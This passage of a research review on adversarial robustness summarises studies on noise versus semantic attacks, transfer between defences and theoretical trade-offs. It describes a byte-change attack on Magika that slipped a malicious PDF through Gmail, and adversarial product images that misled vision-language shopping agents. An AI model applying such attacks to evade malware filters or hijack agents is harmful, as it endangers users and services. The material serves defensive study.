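Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient to find the bytes that most affected its output, and altered only those the file could work without. This resembles an ℓ0 attack on an image. Across seven common file types, changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify the file in 90% of cases.

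The researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail's entire filter and into a second account of their own. This worked only under certain conditions. For example, the file had to be one that common antivirus scanners did not already recognise, and the attack had to avoid other checks that would have sent it to the right scanner. The test was a proof of concept on a live system. It did not target real users or measure what share of malware would get through.

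Google then tried to make the attack harder by retraining Magika from a different random start and keeping the new version secret. An attack that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time when computed on a similar model, compared with 90% when the attacker had the real one. But an attacker could regain much of the lost success rate by training several substitute models and looking for changes that fooled all of them. The researchers therefore developed a stronger defence, which Gmail now uses. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it only 20% of the time.

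Nasr and colleagues don't think their result contradicts the evidence from phishing. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they argue that attackers usually have an easier option than computing changes that fool a model. In Gmail's case, however, fooling Magika was easier than the usual alternative of disguising the malware from a specialist scanner, which takes a lot of work. The kind of attack a system attracts therefore depends on its design, and a public model that determines which checks a file will face is an unusually attractive target for computed changes.

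### Shopping agents in a staged shop

AI agents that act on what they see give attackers a new reason to alter pictures. In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) built an online shop and let two vision-language models use it. Each model received an instruction such as "buy a sweater", looked at screenshots of the shop and chose what to click. One product picture contained noise meant to make the model buy the wrong item. The noise could change each pixel by up to 16/255, four times the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet.

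PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which is PGD without the random start, used the gradients of the model under attack. A third attack used only four publicly available CLIP models and relied on the noise also working against the target model. Each figure comes from 630 trials.

| Attack | LLaVA-v1.5-7B: reported success | LLaVA: fall in correct purchases | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: reported success | Qwen: fall in correct purchases |
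|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | 52.6% | 42.8 points | 6.5% | 4.8 points |
| PGD | 53.8% | 44.0 points | 7.7% | 6.0 points |
| CLIP-based | 66.9% | 57.1 points | 15.5% | 13.8 points |

The reported attack success rates are slightly too high because they count every trial in which the agent failed to buy the right product, including some it would have failed without an attack. With clean pictures, LLaVA bought the right product in 90.2% of trials and Qwen in 98.3%. The drop from those baselines is a fairer measure of the noise's effect.

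The CLIP-based attack worked best on both models, although it never used their gradients. An attacker would therefore not need a copy of the agent, which removes one of the main reasons to doubt that noise attacks are practical. The shop also suits an attacker, because a dishonest seller supplies the picture file.

Still, the difference between the two models is larger than the difference between the attacks. A developer who chose Qwen over LLaVA would avoid most of the damage without any special defence. Paredes La Torre tested no semantic changes, so it is unknown whether a misleading photograph or a false product name would work as well for the seller. The shop was also a simulation with no other safeguards, so this is weaker evidence than the Gmail study.

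### When noise would become the cheaper choice

Attackers may prefer simple tactics because they take less effort, not because noise attacks are weak. According to one comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, the main effort goes into engineering a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark on all of them, so computing the noise is not necessarily the hard part.

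Suppose such a tool costs F to build and almost nothing to run, while disguising pages by hand costs w per page. If both methods work equally well, the tool pays for itself after F/w pages. With F at $10,000 and w at $2, that is 5,000 pages. An attacker who plans to put up a few hundred would spend less by blurring the logos by hand.

Once somebody has built a tool that computes adversarial noise, people can use it without understanding how it works. Artists already do this with Glaze and Nightshade, free programs from the University of Chicago. The programs make small changes to a picture before the artist posts it online, to mislead image generators that later train on it. These artists aren't attacking a deployed classifier, however.

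AI coding agents could make such tools cheaper to build. Nasr and colleagues note that people who can write effective malware often lack the expertise to construct adversarial examples, and an agent might supply that expertise. If an agent cut the cost of the tool in the example to $1,000, the tool would pay for itself after 500 pages instead of 5,000. But an agent can also restyle logos and rewrite web pages. If it also cut the cost of each visible disguise from $2 to 20 cents, the break-even point would return to 5,000 pages. Cheaper expertise would probably lead to more attacks of both kinds, and it would favour noise only if it lowered the cost of noise by a larger proportion.

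Defenders also affect these costs. If a company trained its detector to recognise blurred and restyled logos, phishers would have to work harder on each visible disguise. If disguises then cost $10 a page, the $10,000 tool would pay for itself after 1,000 pages. Better semantic robustness could therefore make noise attacks more attractive, unless the training also protected against noise.

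## Whether robustness to one kind protects against the other

If training a phishing detector on blurred and restyled logos also protected it against adversarial noise, phishers would gain little by switching to noise, and developers could worry less about which kind of robustness to work on first. Training on noise might likewise protect against semantic changes. Researchers test both possibilities by training a network against one kind of change and attacking it with the other.

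Such a test needs an ordinary network for comparison. Suppose a network trained on rotations is 5% accurate under noise. The training helped if the ordinary network scores 0%, but hurt if the ordinary network scores 10%.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* makes a broad comparison in both directions, training each of several copies of ResNet-50 against one attack and then testing it against the others. Besides noise, the attacks include two semantic ones, warping and recolouring. The warping attack moves pixels by small distances that vary smoothly across the picture, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. The recolouring attack computes one rule for changing colours and applies it to the whole picture, so pixels that started with the same colour still match afterwards.

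The test pictures came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For ImageNet-100, the researchers set the attack limits with a human study. Participants saw the original and altered pictures for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between, and said whether the two were the same. At the chosen limits, people noticed the different attacks about equally often, so noise and semantic changes are easier to compare than under conventional limits.

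The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly. AutoAttack generated the adversarial noise. On CIFAR-10, the noise limits were 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ2, and the ℓ2 limit was twice the usual one.

| Pictures | Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ2 noise | Warping | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Warping | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
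| CIFAR-10 | Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 noise | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | Nothing | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | Warping | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 65.3 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | Recolouring | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ∞ noise | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 |
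| ImageNet-100 | ℓ2 noise | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 |

### From semantic training to noise

Neither semantic defence gave useful protection against noise. On CIFAR-10, the warp-trained network labelled 53.9% of warped pictures correctly but only 0.1% of pictures with ℓ∞ noise. The recolour-trained network labelled 8.5% of pictures with ℓ∞ noise correctly on CIFAR-10, but only 0.2% on ImageNet-100. Training against either warping or recolouring also gave little protection against the other, so semantic robustness isn't a single property.

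These scores don't show that semantic training weakens a network against noise. The ordinary network already fails on every picture with noise, so semantic training couldn't have lowered its score. To find out whether semantic training destroys noise robustness, researchers have to start with a network that has some.

Random augmentation, the cheaper remedy, also does little against noise. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, ran each attack at six strengths and combined the results into one score:

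score = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies achieved by adversarial training against that attack).

If a network's accuracies add up to 90 and those of the specially trained networks add up to 360, its score is 25. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as one trained against that attack.

AugMix, one of the augmentation methods they tested, blends several randomly altered copies of each training picture. It raised a ResNet-50's score from 2.7 to 6.1 under ℓ∞ noise and from 6.6 to 13.4 under ℓ2 noise, and it slightly improved clean accuracy. Stylized ImageNet, which repaints the training pictures in other styles, raised the ℓ∞ score only from 2.7 to 2.9.

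AugMix's gain is no larger than the differences among undefended networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on only the hundred test classes scored 7.3 under ℓ∞ noise, and SqueezeNet, a small undefended network, scored 5.2. Networks trained against ℓ∞ noise scored as high as 89.1.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rewrote the benchmark from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in 2023, with new attacks and newer networks. They measured accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and average accuracy under eight other adversarially chosen distortions, such as warping, snow and coloured polygons. The results for networks without noise training, in per cent, were as follows.

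| Network | Clean | Eight distortions | PGD noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 | 86.1 | 27.7 | 15.3 |

CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training picture into another, made the network somewhat better at handling the eight distortions but left it with almost no robustness to noise. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a much larger and more recent network, did better still on the distortions but failed completely under PGD.

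DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, is the exception. It kept some accuracy under adversarial noise without being trained on attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues give this accuracy as 15.3% in one place and 27.7% in another, so the correct figure is uncertain. They also tested only PGD, and a stronger attack might lower the accuracy. DINOv2 differs from ResNet-50 in size, design and data, so its result doesn't show that semantic augmentation makes a model robust to noise.

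### From noise training to colour, warps and rotation

Noise training protects well against slight colour changes. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the recolouring attack from 0.4% to about 54%, compared with 65.0% for training against that attack. On ImageNet-100, the gain was smaller, at more than 28 points. Noise training probably helps because slight recolouring, like noise, changes each pixel only a little. These results don't show whether it protects against large hue shifts like the one that turns a brown dog green.

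Training on noise mostly failed to protect against warps. Networks trained on ℓ∞ noise scored below 5% on both sets of pictures, and only ℓ2 training on ImageNet-100 helped much, reaching 22.8%. Like a small rotation, a warp moves edges across pixels, which changes pixel values far more than the training noise did.

Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary and ℓ∞-trained networks on rotations and shifts, using the same grid search they used to test augmentation. They also searched rotations and shifts separately.

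| Pictures | Training | Clean | Random | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise | 80.21% | 58.33% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ noise | 98.65% | 88.02% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |

Noise training raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about three points under the worst combination of rotation and shift but lowered it in every other test. On MNIST, the noise-trained network lost most of the spatial robustness that the ordinary network had. Shifts caused this loss, since accuracy under the worst rotation hardly changed. When Engstrom and colleagues added adversarial noise to rotated and shifted images, the losses from the two attacks roughly added up, which suggests that they exploit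 separate weaknesses.

The choice of search can reverse the CIFAR-10 result. When the search used gradient steps on the angle and shifts, the noise-trained network was 33.24% accurate and the ordinary one 62.69%, so noise training seems to do great harm. The stronger grid search reduced both accuracies to a few per cent.

Qiu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained face recognition network that checks whether two photographs show the same person. It was 46.7% accurate under PGD noise but only 10% accurate when they edited attributes such as hair colour or eyeglasses. At a comparable setting, their edits fooled undefended networks almost every time, so training against noise may have helped slightly, but it gave little protection against the edits.

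### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

An attacker could also make changes other than warping and recolouring, so Kang and colleagues tested noise-trained networks on six attacks not used in training: ℓ1 noise, warping, fog, snow, a streaky texture called Gabor noise, and changes to the picture's compressed JPEG data.

Their 2019 results showed that robustness to one kind of attack can partly transfer to others. The average score over the six attacks rose from 14.0 for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 50.7 for the best one trained on ℓ2 noise, and the individual scores improved substantially for every attack except fog. The protection failed against strong warps, although a test with only weak warps would have suggested that the network handled warps well.

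With ℓ∞ training, raising the budget eventually made the network less robust to unforeseen attacks. At a training budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, the network scored 72.1 under ℓ∞ noise and averaged 42.3 under the six unforeseen attacks. At a budget of 32, it scored 88.1 under ℓ∞ noise but averaged 31.8 under the unforeseen attacks. A developer who chose between the two networks by their ℓ∞ scores would pick the one that is less robust to the unforeseen attacks.

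The 2023 version used eight attacks and reported plain accuracies. For ResNet-50, the percentages of pictures labelled correctly were:

| Attack | Ordinary | CutMix | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Warping | 4.4 | 17.9 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood grain | 6.3 | 15.5 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch (shifted colour bars) | 0.4 | 2.5 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Coloured polygons | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
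| Pixelation | 0.3 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 3.0 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor noise | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Average | 1.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude from the averages that ℓ2 training generalises better than ℓ∞ training, but the whole difference comes from the JPEG attack. Without it, the averages are 10.2% for ℓ2 training and 10.4% for ℓ∞ training. The JPEG attack is also the least semantic of the eight, since it makes small changes to the numbers in a compressed file.

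Noise training helped with snow, wood grain and glitches. CutMix helped more with warping, and the CutMix network's clean accuracy was more than 20 points higher than that of either noise-trained network.

The other seven attacks are also only partly semantic. A person can describe snow on a picture in words, but the snow attack uses PGD to set the brightness of each flake, so it optimizes far more parameters than a rotation attack does. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a network's accuracy under randomized versions of their attacks correlated with its score on ImageNet-C. Under the optimized versions, networks behaved more as they do under noise attacks. Some of the transfer may therefore come from resistance to gradient search rather than from robustness to snow or wood grain as such.

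Results from newer networks weaken the case for noise training as the best general defence. A vision transformer trained on ℓ∞ noise averaged 25.8% over the eight attacks, close to DINOv2's 27.7%. Without the JPEG attack, the transformer's average falls to 22.0%, about the same as ConvNeXt-V2-large's 21.9%, while DINOv2's rises to 29.6%. The figures show that a network can handle many unforeseen distortions relatively well with no resistance to noise, but they don't isolate the effect of noise training because the networks differ in size and training data.

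Augmentation and noise training can also complement each other. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, networks averaged 15.0% accuracy with PixMix augmentation, 41.4% with ℓ∞ training at 8/255, and 47.4% with both.

### Training on changes that people barely notice

The researchers behind *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* tried to cover noise, warps and recolouring with a single limit. A pixel budget large enough to include a small warp would also include noise that ruins the picture. They therefore limited the LPIPS distance instead. If φ(x) stands for a neural network's rescaled internal responses to picture x, the distance is

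d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

In their human study, this distance closely followed how often people noticed a change, with a correlation of 0.94 when it was computed from AlexNet's responses. Small warps, recolourings and noise patterns that people found about equally noticeable also had similar distances, even though their pixel norms differed widely.

Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training with this new limit. To find a harmful picture x′, the trainer searches for the one that maximises

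loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The second term is zero when the distance is within the limit ε, so only the loss counts. Beyond ε, this term adds a penalty that grows with the excess distance at a rate set by λ. The network then trains on the result. One version measures the distance with the network being trained, and another uses a separate AlexNet.

On ImageNet-100, the first version was 72.6% accurate on clean pictures, 45.0% under ℓ∞ noise, 51.3% under warping and 45.1% under recolouring, although it had trained on none of those attacks. The researchers emphasise a stricter measure, which counts a picture only if the network withstands all five attacks (ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, JPEG changes, warping and recolouring). By that measure, the first version scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for the ℓ2-trained network. The gap in average accuracy over the five attacks is much smaller, 46.4%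 to 39.5%, so perceptual training mainly helped against the attacks that the ℓ2-trained network handled worst.

This broader protection came with less robustness to ℓ∞ noise. On CIFAR-10, the same version had 82.4% clean accuracy and 30.2% under ℓ∞ noise, compared with 49.0% for the network trained for that noise. An attack that searched directly within the LPIPS limit still reduced the version's accuracy to 2.1%.

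Later tests found a smaller benefit. On a hundred-class version of their benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 26.2% for a network with perceptual training and 22.6% for the best network trained on pixel noise. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's higher-level features raised the perceptually trained network's average to 29.5%.

### Why noise training helps with blur and hurts with fog

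In Kang's tests, fog was the only attack that ℓ2 training did not help with, and adversarial training also does not help with random fog. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, started from an earlier finding that on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, adversarial training made networks better at handling random noise and many kinds of blur, but worse at handling fog and changes of contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

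Their explanation uses the fact that any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. If four pixels in a row all have the value 100, fog that adds 20 to each gives 120, 120, 120, 120, which is a low-frequency change. Noise might give 108, 92, 108, 92, which is a high-frequency change. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes that noise but leaves the fog unchanged.

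Yin and colleagues proposed that noise training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns of light and dark. The network then performs better on images with corrupted detail and worse on images with corrupted broad patterns.

To test this, they added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded the errors at each frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on random noise both made networks far more robust at high frequencies, but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. When the pictures contained random noise limited to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two.

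Yin and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by putting a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies from its input, so that it had to use broad patterns. The network became better at handling noise and blur and worse at handling fog and contrast changes, as noise-trained networks do.

A network that learns to resist one low-frequency change doesn't necessarily resist another. A network trained on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on fog itself. In the densest fog, its accuracy was 46.26%, compared with 74.29% for the ordinary network. Fog has a structure that its frequencies alone don't capture. AutoAugment, a varied set of augmentations optimised for clean accuracy, worked better, improving results on nearly all the corruptions.

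In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured a network's sensitivity to different image frequencies by splitting its gradient with respect to the pixels into frequencies. They found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. A developer therefore can't assume that every noise-trained network has the same weakness as the ones Yin's group tested in 2019, and would have to test it on fog and contrast changes to find out.

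### Noise-trained CLIP models on difficult photographs

Recent evidence on vision-language models points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (April 2026), Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues audited 22 models. Six were versions of CLIP that other researchers had made robust by fine-tuning them on adversarial noise. Jia and colleagues tested them on two collections of difficult photographs, among other things.

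ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that people label correctly about 90% of the time but ordinary classifiers get wrong. RTA-100 contains 1,000 photographs of objects with the wrong words physically attached to them, such as a printed or handwritten label naming something else. Such words can mislead CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text.

| Model | ImageNet-A | RTA-100 |
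|---|---|---|
| Robust CLIP | 34.17% | 31.6% |
| Standard CLIP | Higher, shown only in a chart | Higher, shown only in a chart |

Jia and colleagues conclude that noise training can amplify weaknesses to natural changes. The size of the effect is unclear without stated figures for standard CLIP, and the gap could have other explanations.

One possible explanation is that noise fine-tuning made the models worse at classification in general. Jia and colleagues describe the robust and standard models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures as comparable, but they also write that robust versions often lose performance on standard benchmarks. Suppose standard CLIP labels 75% of ordinary pictures and 60% of difficult ones correctly, while a robust version manages 65% and 45%. An undefended model that also labels 65% of ordinary pictures correctly might do just as badly on the difficult ones. Comparing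 the robust version with such a model would show whether noise training causes any harm beyond the general loss of accuracy.

ImageNet-A includes only photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified while giving the correct label less than 15% confidence. A model that makes the same kinds of mistakes as ResNet-50 will therefore score worse on it than an equally accurate model with different weaknesses. If noise fine-tuning made CLIP's mistakes more like ResNet-50's, its ImageNet-A score would exaggerate its trouble with difficult photographs. This problem doesn't affect RTA-100 in the same way, so CLIP's lower score there is somewhat better evidence.

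The groups of models also differ. The audit included six robust models, three standard models from OpenAI, and one CLIP model with a ResNet design. A fairer test would compare each robust model with the exact model its developers fine-tuned to make it.

Robust CLIP still gets about two-thirds of these photographs wrong, so the audit is good evidence that noise training doesn't solve the problems they pose. It is weaker evidence that noise training causes those problems. SigLIP2, a family of models with a different training method and data, did best overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may explain this, which fits DINOv2's strong results on unforeseen distortions.

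### Which transfers the evidence supports

Transfer depends on the particular change, so "noise" and "semantic" are too broad as categories for predicting it.

| Training | Change at test time | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Warping, recolouring or random augmentation | Computed noise | Little or no protection |
| Noise | Slight recolouring | Substantial protection |
| Noise | Random noise and many kinds of blur | Better accuracy |
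| Noise | Searched snow, wood grain and glitches | Partial protection |
| Noise | Small warps | Usually slight protection, more with ℓ2 training on ImageNet-100 |
| Noise | Rotations and shifts | Almost no protection on CIFAR-10, and a large loss on MNIST |
| Noise | Fog and contrast | Lower accuracy in the CIFAR-10 tests |
| Noise | Difficult photographs and misleading labels | No protection shown for CLIP, and possibly some harm |
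| Perceptual distance | Noise, warps and recolouring | Moderate protection against all three, with lower clean accuracy |

Noise training transfers best to changes that alter each pixel slightly or mainly affect fine detail. A developer who expects tilted cameras, fog or misleading labels has to train and test for those separately.

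## Whether the two kinds of robustness must trade off

The two kinds of robustness trade off if, beyond some point, improving one must reduce the other. A network trained only against adversarial noise usually remains vulnerable to rotation, and vice versa, but a single network might still learn to withstand both. Researchers have looked for a trade-off by proving theorems about simplified data and by training networks for both kinds of robustness at once.

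### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) proves a trade-off for an artificial task adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and a list of numbers called features, which stand for pixels.

- The strong feature equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise.
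- Each of the d weak features is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 2/√d in size, and a fixed pattern decides which weak features lean towards the label and which lean away from it.

With d = 10,000, each mean is 0.02 from zero, so a single weak feature indicates the right label only 50.8% of the time. A classifier that uses the pattern to combine all 10,000 features is right about 97.7% of the time.

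The noise attacker may change every feature by up to 4/√d, or 0.04 here. This can move each weak feature's mean from 0.02 to −0.02, so the weak features together point to the wrong label. The strong feature hardly changes, because 0.04 is small compared with its value of 1 or −1.

A rotation keeps the strong feature in place, like the pixel at the centre of a picture, and moves the weak features around a circle, so their pattern no longer matches the one the classifier learned. Rotation makes no difference in Tsipras's original task, which has no such pattern because all the weak features correlate with the label in the same way.

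Kamath and colleagues define spatial accuracy as accuracy after a random rotation. Their theorem states that if adversarial accuracy is at least 1 − η, then

spatial accuracy ≤ η · p / (1 − p).

If p is 0.95, the fraction p/(1 − p) is 19, so an adversarial accuracy of 0.99 would limit spatial accuracy to 0.19, which looks like a severe trade-off. If adversarial accuracy is below about 0.947, the limit is above 1 and doesn't constrain spatial accuracy.

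The proof compares two inputs that look alike. One is labeled +1, but the attacker has reversed its weak features. The other is labeled −1 and is unaltered. The weak features point to −1 in both, so a classifier that relies on them gets the first wrong and the second right. The strong feature helps to tell the two apart, but it is wrong 5% of the time. As a result, every 19 points of accuracy without noise come with at least one point of error under noise.

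### Why the severe case cannot occur

The proof in the supplement to *Can we have it all?* confirms the direction of the theorem, but no classifier can have 99% adversarial accuracy in this task. An attacker may choose to change nothing, so adversarial accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. A classifier with 99% adversarial accuracy would therefore need at least 99% clean accuracy, but the proof limits its clean accuracy to 19%. The two requirements are compatible only if adversarial accuracy is at most p, which is 95% here.

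At 95% adversarial accuracy, spatial accuracy can be at most 95%. A simple classifier reaches both figures by using the strong feature and ignoring the weak ones. It is right 95% of the time on unaltered, rotated and attacked inputs.

According to the supplement, an attacker can achieve the effect of a rotation with noise inside the budget. Spatial accuracy in this task therefore can't be lower than adversarial accuracy, so good noise robustness guarantees good spatial robustness.

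The conflict is in the other direction. Tsipras and colleagues proved that high clean accuracy limits adversarial accuracy. With p = 0.95, a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with at least 96% has at most 76%. Classifiers can reach these clean accuracies by using the weak features. Likewise, a classifier needs the weak features to exceed 95% spatial accuracy on rotated inputs, and noise can reverse those features.

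The trade-off in this task is therefore steep, but only over the last five percentage points of accuracy. To apply the theorem to photographs, a developer would need to know how much of a network's accuracy depends on features that faint noise can reverse, which the theorem gives no way to determine.

### Rotations that move the strong feature

The simple classifier succeeds because rotation never moves the strong feature. Tramèr and Boneh studied a similar task in which the strong feature can move. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) describes how a rotation or shift in that task swaps the strong feature with one of the weak ones. If a classifier uses only the number in the strong feature's usual position, that number may now be nearly useless. Relying on the weak features helps against the spatial attacker, but the noise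 attacker makes those features unreliable.

Rowe and colleagues used this task to study an attacker who rotates a picture and then adds noise to it. They assumed that the strong feature could move to any of d/8 positions. A linear classifier, which adds up the features with fixed weights, can be more than 99% accurate without an attack, but under this attack no linear classifier can do better than guessing, which is 50% accurate.

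This result is much harsher than Kamath's, but it covers only linear classifiers. Rowe and colleagues point out that the limit may not apply to deep networks, and they got far better results in their own experiments with them.

### Shift invariance and the distance to the boundary

A different argument concerns how far a picture lies from the boundary between two labels. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) considered two grey pictures (value 0), one with a single white dot (value 1) and the other with a single black dot (value −1).

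If the classifier only has to separate these two pictures, it can compare the values at the dot. The pictures are 2 apart in ℓ2 distance, and the best boundary is 1 from each.

Now suppose the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot is. A linear classifier can then use only the total brightness, because that is all that stays the same when the dot moves. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture, an attacker can cancel the white dot's contribution by darkening each of the 1,024 pixels by 1/1,024. That change has an ℓ2 length of 1/32, which is 32 times smaller than the change needed before. In general, the distance shrinks from 1 to 1/√d for a picture with d pixels.

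Singla and colleagues then trained real networks on MNIST, varying only how the networks treated the edges of the picture, which controls how much a shift affects the answer. The share of pictures that kept their label after a random shift ranged from about 15% to 98% across the networks. The networks that handled shifts more consistently were less robust to noise.

They found a similar pattern among standard networks. AlexNet was the least consistent under shifts and the most robust to noise among the convolutional networks they compared on ImageNet. That comparison is weaker evidence, since AlexNet differs from later networks in many other ways.

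One of their experiments shows that the effect of shift invariance on adversarial robustness depends on the data. They built a dataset from waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The shift-invariant network needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.272 before it made an error, compared with 0.129 for a fully connected network, so the invariant network was more robust. With random patterns instead of waves, it was less robust, at 0.033 compared with 0.113 for the fully connected network. Shifting a wave only produces a mixture of waves already in its class, while shifting a random pattern produces a new pattern that the network also has to fit.

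### Colours that help to identify the object

Changes in hue and brightness raise a similar problem when colour helps tell the classes apart. Xie, He and Fang (2026) proved in *TaFD* that ignoring colour can make a network more sensitive to noise.

In a simple example, two numbers describe a picture, one for colour and one for shape. The direction that best separates two classes is 0.6 in colour and 0.8 in shape, and the network's output has to rise by 1 for each unit moved in that direction. A sensitivity of 0.6 to colour and 0.8 to shape achieves this, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and gives the network an overall sensitivity of 1.

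If the network has to ignore colour, it must rely on shape alone. Its sensitivity to shape has to rise to 1.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Noise of a given ℓ2 length can then change the output by 25% more.

The trade-off disappears if colour carries no information about the class. The proof also covers only very small changes and compares the least sensitive network with one that ignores colour. It is consistent with the finding that noise training protects against slight recolouring, because reducing a network's overall sensitivity also limits how much a colour change can affect its output.

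### Budgets large enough to change the correct label

Noise training can also go too far and make a network ignore changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a photograph labelled "tennis ball". One altered version has an ℓ2 distance of 24.3 from the original, and a person can hardly see the difference. Another is slightly closer to the original, at 23.2, but the tennis ball is gone and a strawberry remains.

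A network that kept its answer for every change up to 24.3 would still label the second picture a tennis ball, a failure called excessive invariance. A smaller budget would avoid this failure here, but would not cover the harmless change at 24.3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that finding a distance measure that always matches human judgment about such cases is as hard as solving the classification task.

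In one test, researchers edited 50 MNIST digits by hand, within limits on the size of the change, to make each look like a different digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4), at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label for 88% of the edited digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network certified to keep the original, correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change within the same limit. On the hand-edited digits, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The network kept its original labels, as guaranteed, but the edits had made those labels wrong.

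Training with larger budgets made the problem worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain at the more usual MNIST budget of 0.3. On digits altered by an automated method, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and a noise-trained one 0% of the time. However, people judged that only 21 digits had changed label, and the undefended network also scored 0% in the earlier test by Jacobsen and colleagues.

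The usual budgets for photographs are much smaller. The tennis ball disappeared at an ℓ2 distance of 23.2, nearly eight times the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues raise concerns about defences that aim for robustness to perturbations of 32/255, four times the usual ℓ∞ budget. Excessive invariance is therefore a strong reason not to keep raising the budget, but a weaker reason to avoid training at the usual one.

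Semantic training can reduce excessive invariance. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during noise training, the networks agreed with people more often about the altered digits. At large noise budgets, the networks still did worse than an undefended network, and training them to withstand both kinds of change became harder.

### One network for noise and every angle

Kamath and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. They tested accuracy under adversarial noise with PGD at 8/255, and spatial accuracy with random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network labelled correctly.

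| Training | Clean | PGD noise | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89 | 0.05 | 33.99 |
| Rotation | 85.00 | 0.00 | 83.78 |
| Noise | 80.08 | 44.88 | 33.07 |
| Noise, then rotation | 85.46 | 0.00 | 83.99 |
| Rotation, then noise | 81.03 | 45.80 | 33.19 |
| Both together | 54.60 | 32.79 | 53.69 |
| Both, gradually harder | 64.96 | 36.01 | 61.41 |
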